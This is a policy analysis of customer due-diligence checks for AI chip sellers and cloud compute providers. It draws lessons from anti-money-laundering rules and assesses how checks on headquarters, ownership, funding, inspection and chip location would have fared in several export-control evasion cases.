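The usual estimates of success are tiny. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the money laundered worldwide in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, and estimated that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2 percent of such money:

$1.6 trillion × 0.002 ≈ $3 billion

Ronald Pol calculated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the rules reduced criminal finances by less than 0.1 percent, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times what governments recovered.

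All of these numbers are uncertain. Criminals don't report their income, so the total for criminal income is based on rough estimates of drug sales and other crimes. Figures for the cost of compliance come largely from industry surveys, some of them by companies that sell compliance software and benefit from making the cost look high.

Seizures are also a poor measure of what the checks achieve. If a bank turns away a drug trafficker, the authorities seize nothing, yet he has to find a slower or more expensive way to move his money. The 0.2 percent measures only what governments recover, and nobody has a good estimate of how much more crime there would be without the rules. The shell company experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers knew how many suspicious requests they had sent.

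David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became "a tick-box process". The 100% figure is an exaggeration, since banks in the experiment refused some risky customers. Findley, Gullo and colleagues also found that formation agents complied more in countries with stricter laws, although strictness accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. Stricter laws seem to help somewhat, but much depends on whether anyone enforces them.

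### From bank accounts to chips

A compute provider has some advantages over a bank. A large bank opens accounts for thousands of small companies and can't spend weeks on each. BIS's threshold for remote access corresponds to about 760 H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a customer at that level pays

760 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $13 million a year

A check costing $50,000 would be 0.4 percent of that. The provider could afford to interview the customer's managers, read its accounts and visit its offices, which no bank would do for an ordinary business account.

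Computing providers also have more time than banks to act on a problem they missed at first. Money can pass through three countries in an afternoon, so a bank that spots the problem the next day may have nothing left to freeze. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the servers stay in one place throughout, so a provider can still question the customer and cut off access.

The bank experiment did not test whether companies check their biggest customers less strictly. Banks showed no preference for a company with $30 million in revenue, but that is a modest customer for a bank. A young cloud company that gets half its income from one tenant might be much less willing to ask that tenant awkward questions.

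Resale can hide the final customer from a compute provider. A bank that handles payments for another bank has a similar problem, because it usually has to rely on the other bank's checks on the people sending the money.

New companies are also common in this market. A bank can often tell whether a new customer's payments look normal by comparing them with those of older customers in the same trade. An honest company that rents out AI chips may be two years old and growing rapidly, with borrowed money and a single customer. Megaspeed's growth was extraordinary, but a seller had few established businesses of the same kind to compare it with.

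Banks can also pool what they learn. They report suspicious transactions to a national agency, which can connect reports from different banks. American law also protects banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering. Chip sellers and compute providers have no comparable system, so a company that refuses a suspicious order, as one did in the Tommy Shad English case, has no routine way to warn the others.

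## Which customer checks would have worked in these cases

Most plans for checking compute providers' customers start from the rules for banks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers investigate any customer who used about as much computation as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which at the time meant a handful of developers. The Commerce Department, other researchers and at least one AI company have since produced different designs.

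### Proposals for checking compute customers

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. The warning signs include directors with ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, and money from an unclear source. A customer that could not explain its funding might lose access.

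Egan and Heim also wanted the export rules to require a licence for large rentals of computing power to listed firms. They did not want to bar other Chinese companies from renting, because they thought the government should first find out who was renting and how much. Under this scheme, iFlytek would have needed a licence for any large rental. INF Tech, which was not on the Entity List, would only have had to identify itself.

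Their threshold counts the operations a customer performs over time, while BIS's threshold of 2026 measures the speed of the chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, INF Tech's 2,304 chips could do about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly GPT-4's total, they would reach it after

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 8.7 million seconds, or about 100 days

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, after about 50 and 80 days. BIS's threshold applies from the first day. This difference in timing may be small in practice, because a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate a contract in advance. But a running total catches small rentals that last for years, which BIS's threshold misses.

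*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives providers a larger role, which includes securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. Providers can do some of this checking without reading a customer's data. They can see how many chips a customer rents and for how many hours, which is much harder to falsify than a name, billing address or IP address. Power use and the traffic between machines also help distinguish training from other work. In one set of experiments, software identified the type of AI model used in a job with 95 percent accuracy, though researchers had run most of the jobs themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

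In January 2024 the Commerce Department tried to require American cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The proposed rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, and a later executive order on AI added model training to it. Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, contact details, IP addresses and source of payment. They would have verified the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or had "substantial control" over it. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal set no minimum size and covered even free trials.

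This rule would not have covered Megaspeed or Indosat, which rented computing power to INF Tech, because neither is an American provider. It would have covered ByteDance's rental from Oracle and the Amazon accounts that Chinese universities obtained through intermediaries. But the rule was about identifying customers, so a Chinese university that gave its real name could have kept renting.

The proposal seems to have stalled. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions. Two months later, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as not enacted. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 covers data centres abroad but not chips that stay in the United States, so the two rules together would have left a much smaller gap than either alone.

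More recent work has focused on the companies that sell chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that exporters use specialised software to trace the owners of high-risk customers, and that auditors accredited by BIS then confirm that they have done so. BIS would compare the audit reports with its own export records to find any large customer without a report. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated buyer could still get past them. They rate inspections and location checks higher, and comparing a customer's order with its line of business lower. These ratings are their own judgments and are not based on tests.

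### Anthropic's ownership test

A company can also set its own test. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and those companies' foreign subsidiaries could use Claude to improve rival models.

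BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would apply to foreign customers at least half owned by listed firms. Anthropic's test depends on where the majority owner is headquartered, so it covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies that no government has accused of anything. It also covers American subsidiaries, which the Affiliates Rule leaves out. Aivres would fail Anthropic's test if Inspur Electronic owned all of it, as corporate records showed in early 2025. A company owned equally by a Chinese firm and an American firm would not exceed Anthropic's ownership threshold, but Anthropic also excludes customers that someone in an unsupported region controls through ownership.

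Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its rivals from copying its models. But it also gives up sales, and Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive expected this to affect revenue.

### Eight checks and six cases

The table shows how eight checks would have worked in the main cases. "Yes" means that a competent check would probably have given the seller or provider good reason to refuse or investigate the deal. "Perhaps" means that the answer depends on disputed or unpublished facts. The smuggling ring is the one that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A customer fails the ownership test if listed firms own at least half of it. The results for the ownership and headquarters tests are for a seller or provider that applied them to buyers and remote users everywhere, even where the law did not require it.

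| Case | Name screening | Ownership test | Headquarters test | Beneficial ownership and control | Source of funds | Inspection | Workload monitoring | Chip location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophgo | No | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |
| Nettrix | No | No | AI chips only | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |
| Aivres | No | Perhaps, from March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
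| Megaspeed | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| INF Tech | No | No | Yes | Not needed | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Smuggling ring | No | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes |

Name screening fails in every row, partly because of how these cases became known. When a seller turns down a listed firm that orders under its own name, newspapers have nothing to investigate. Sellers still need to check names, but they need other checks too.

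The headquarters test would clearly have worked in more of these cases than any other check. In Sophgo's case, it depended on TSMC recognising that the chip was too powerful for any Chinese customer. For Aivres, Nvidia would have learned from the test that the ultimate parent was Chinese, although this had no legal consequence for a sale inside California. INF Tech never hid that it was in Shanghai. Nettrix was also openly Chinese, but the test would not have stopped it from buying ordinary server processors. The result for Megaspeed is uncertain because BIS has not settled what counts as a headquarters.

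The ownership test could have caught only Aivres, and only after BIS listed Inspur Electronic in March 2025. Asking who controls a company goes further than asking what percentage each owner holds. A supplier that visited Aivres would have found Inspur's old offices and staff. At Nettrix it would have found Sugon's former managers, who could have been running an independent business. Sophgo's known ties were to Bitmain and would not have led a supplier to Huawei. A smuggling ring's front company may have an owner who only signs papers, and the experiments with banks suggest that routine document checks often miss such people.

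Megaspeed is the clearest case for asking who is paying, since it had $5.7 million in cash before it imported billions of dollars' worth of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and procurement intelligence is well suited to finding hidden computing projects because they are so expensive. It estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) would cost about $441 million under one proposed set of rules. TSMC might also have asked who was paying for Sophgo's $500 million of wafers, if Sophgo could not have paid for them out of its own business. Nobody has published whether it could, so the table says "perhaps". Asking would have achieved little with INF Tech, which was renting openly for itself.

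An inspection would have exposed the alleged smuggling ring if the inspector had tested the machines. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the dummy servers carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of the company's representatives in advance, check their credentials on arrival, and check that the equipment works.

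Another suggestion avoids the visit. BIS would pick a chip at random from a register and ask its owner to deliver it to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be very difficult if the chip were in Shanghai. Such a request should not disrupt an honest data centre much. A study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that the centre already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

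Inspections would have been less certain to work in the other cases. TSMC could have asked Sophgo to show it the finished product and name its buyers, but Sophgo might have had some genuine chips to show. A visit to Nettrix's factory might have revealed servers on their way to Sugon, if the Chinese authorities had let an inspector in.

Checking the chips' location would have helped with the smuggling ring, and with Megaspeed if any of its chips went to China. In the other four cases, the chips were where the seller or landlord expected. Monitoring workloads might have shown that INF Tech was training a model, but not whether the model was for a bank or an army. Companies that sold the hardware had no workloads to monitor.

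Together, three checks would have given a seller or provider a clear warning in five of the six cases: applying the headquarters test to buyers and users, asking large customers where their money came from, and inspecting the chips after delivery. Nettrix is the exception, because it was a real manufacturer that could lawfully buy much of what it wanted.

### How long BIS took to list affiliates

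Good checks by sellers matter more when the list is slow to change. These are the delays between the listing of a parent or alleged beneficiary and BIS's action against the related company:

| Listed firm | Related company | BIS listed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (16 May 2019) | 68 affiliates | The same day | None |
| Huawei | 46 more affiliates | August 2019 | 3 months |
| Huawei | 38 more affiliates | August 2020 | 15 months |
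| Huawei | Sophgo | January 2025 | 5 years 8 months |
| Sugon (24 June 2019) | Nettrix | 25 March 2025 | 5 years 9 months |
| Inspur Group (2 March 2023) | Six Inspur companies | 25 March 2025 | 2 years 3 weeks |
| Inspur Group | Aivres | Not listed by early December 2026 | 3 years 9 months so far |

The Sophgo figure overstates how slowly BIS acted. The alleged diversion began in 2023, and BIS acted about three months after TechInsights found the TSMC die. Nettrix did not exist when BIS listed Sugon. The Inspur delay is harder to excuse, because suppliers were asking about the subsidiaries within days.

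If a frontier training run takes 90 days, 23 consecutive runs would fit in the 2,101 days between the listings of Sugon and Nettrix, and eight would fit in the 754 days in the Inspur case. Megaspeed and INF Tech are not in the table because neither had a known listed parent, so BIS had no earlier listing to extend.

### False alarms

A check that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if very few customers are hiding something. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are hidden affiliates of listed firms. Its check catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else:

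true alarms = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one alarm in twelve is correct. Staff who investigate 200 innocent customers to find 18 guilty ones will probably start approving flagged customers without proper checks.

Now suppose that the provider applies the same check only to its 200 largest customers, and that 10 of these are hidden affiliates:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

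false alarms = 190 × 0.02 ≈ 4

About 70 percent of the alarms are now correct. If a full investigation costs $50,000, the provider spends about $600,000 for each affiliate it finds in the first example and about $72,000 in the second.

These numbers are invented, and a 90 percent success rate is optimistic. A large customer with something to hide can also afford better lawyers and more convincing front companies. But even if the check caught only half of the hidden affiliates among the large customers, five of its nine alarms would be true, which is still far better than one in twelve. This is a strong argument for a high threshold. It also suggests that workload monitoring should not be a provider's first check, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 5 percent of 9,980 ordinary customers would produce about 500 false alarms.

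The provider could reduce the false alarms by running a second check on everyone it had flagged. If this check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 16 true alarms and 4 false ones in the first example. But two checks that rely on the same company register are not independent, because one false entry can make both checks wrong.

### Customers who use several providers

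A threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller amounts. This is called structuring, and Congress eventually made it a crime. A customer who needs a lot of computing power could likewise split the work among providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can do this too, and can use providers in several countries.

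Splitting a training run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that it has become much more feasible. For example, INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, needed to synchronise its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is uncertain how often anyone will try splitting a run. Developers who did would have to manage several contracts and put up with slower training, so most would presumably prefer a single large cluster if they could get one.

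No provider can tell from its own records that a customer has split its order among several companies. If INF Tech had rented four of its 32 racks from each of eight companies, each rental would have been below BIS's present threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other about their customers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and Egan and Heim ask for similar guidance on compute. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This works only if both companies have recorded the customer under the same name or the same owner.

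Reporting to BIS would avoid most of the competition problem, since BIS could add up the totals itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report twice a year how much computation each large customer has used. That is too slow for training, because a developer could complete a 90-day run before any provider's first report was due. A report when the customer signs the contract would be more useful, since BIS could still intervene.

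### Resellers and sellers' incentives

The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their resellers. Amazon would have had to require a foreign reseller such as Yunda Technology, which sold Shenzhen University its account, to verify its own customers and keep records of how it did so. This is sensible for a reseller that wants to keep its supplier, but if a reseller's whole business is hiding its customers, the provider would also need some right to audit the records and a contract that lets it cut off the service.

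Chip sales have no such chain of responsibility. Nvidia and the server makers are generally responsible for a reseller's diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American officials have trouble getting foreign resellers' records. C4ADS has called for end-user checks after the sale and says companies should treat compliance as a continuing obligation. A manufacturer could enforce such checks by withholding the next shipment.

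Sellers have an obvious reason not to check their customers closely. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Compute providers would probably do the same if the due diligence BIS now requires went unenforced for a decade. Egan and Heim also recommend rewards for employees who report violations. These would be particularly useful when the people breaking the rules work for the seller, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

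Independent auditors would help with the same problem, but only if the exporter can't pick a lenient one. BIS could assign the auditor itself, or repeat a sample of the audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors that missed too much.

### Privacy and small providers

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument that customer checks for cloud providers are incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy, and says it is doubtful that large-scale monitoring would be legal or commercially viable. The objection has some force against the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to collect personal details from everyone who opened an account. It is weaker when a provider asks a company spending millions of dollars who owns it, because the company has normally had to give its bank the same information.

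Privacy is a bigger problem once a model is in use than during training. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts training customers, who are few and sign up for long jobs, with the enormous number of small, often automated requests sent to finished models. Checking what each request is for would mean reading what users write, which a scheme that aims only to control training doesn't need to do.

BIS put the yearly cost of the 2024 proposal at anywhere between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide partly because BIS did not know whether 25 companies would have to comply or 1,837. In the high estimate, the average is

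$171.7 million ÷ 1,837 ≈ $93,000 a company

Amazon would hardly notice this cost, but for a web host with ten employees it could be more than an employee's salary. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) says that most of the group's members, which include cloud providers and web hosts, are small or medium-sized. BIS refused to exempt small companies because hackers could have moved to them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of stopping hackers but called the proposed measures ineffective.

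The reason for including small companies does not apply to AI training. A hacker may need only one server, while a frontier developer needs thousands of advanced chips, which an ordinary web host does not have. An exemption should depend on how many of these chips a provider has, not how many people it employs, because a neocloud with 30 staff can run a very large cluster. BIS estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording them would take 20 minutes on average. That may be enough time to check someone renting a web server, but it is not enough to find out who controls Megaspeed.

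### Barring named developers from frontier training

A government might bar certain AI developers by name from training frontier models, perhaps because they had broken safety rules, and tell compute providers to refuse them. The headquarters test, which did best in the table, would then be of little use, because it restricts every company from a country and a barred developer might be in the same city as its law-abiding competitors. The government would have to rely on checks of names, ownership and control, which a barred developer's managers could get round by setting up a new company. Sugon's former managers took only about six months to set up Nettrix, which the listing did not cover.

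A government could instead require a licence for every large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers deny computing power above a threshold to anyone they have not verified, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how providers could refuse unlicensed firms. A new company would then start with no access and have to explain who ran it, who was paying and what it planned to train. The foundry rule treats chip designers in much the same way. Honest newcomers would have to wait for approval, but few companies try to train at the frontier in any year.

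Officials would still have to decide whether an applicant was a barred developer under another name. They could use the warning signs in the Treasury's guidance on sham transactions, but they would also need to ask questions that matter more in AI than in most industries, such as who wrote the training code and whether the new company started from the old one's models. Engineers often change jobs, so a rule that barred any company employing a few of the barred developer's former engineers would punish people who had left a bad employer.

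Provider checks also can't cover a developer that owns its data centres, because it doesn't rent computing power from a provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power. A company can't be relied on to refuse itself service, so the government would have to check its records and inspect its machines directly.
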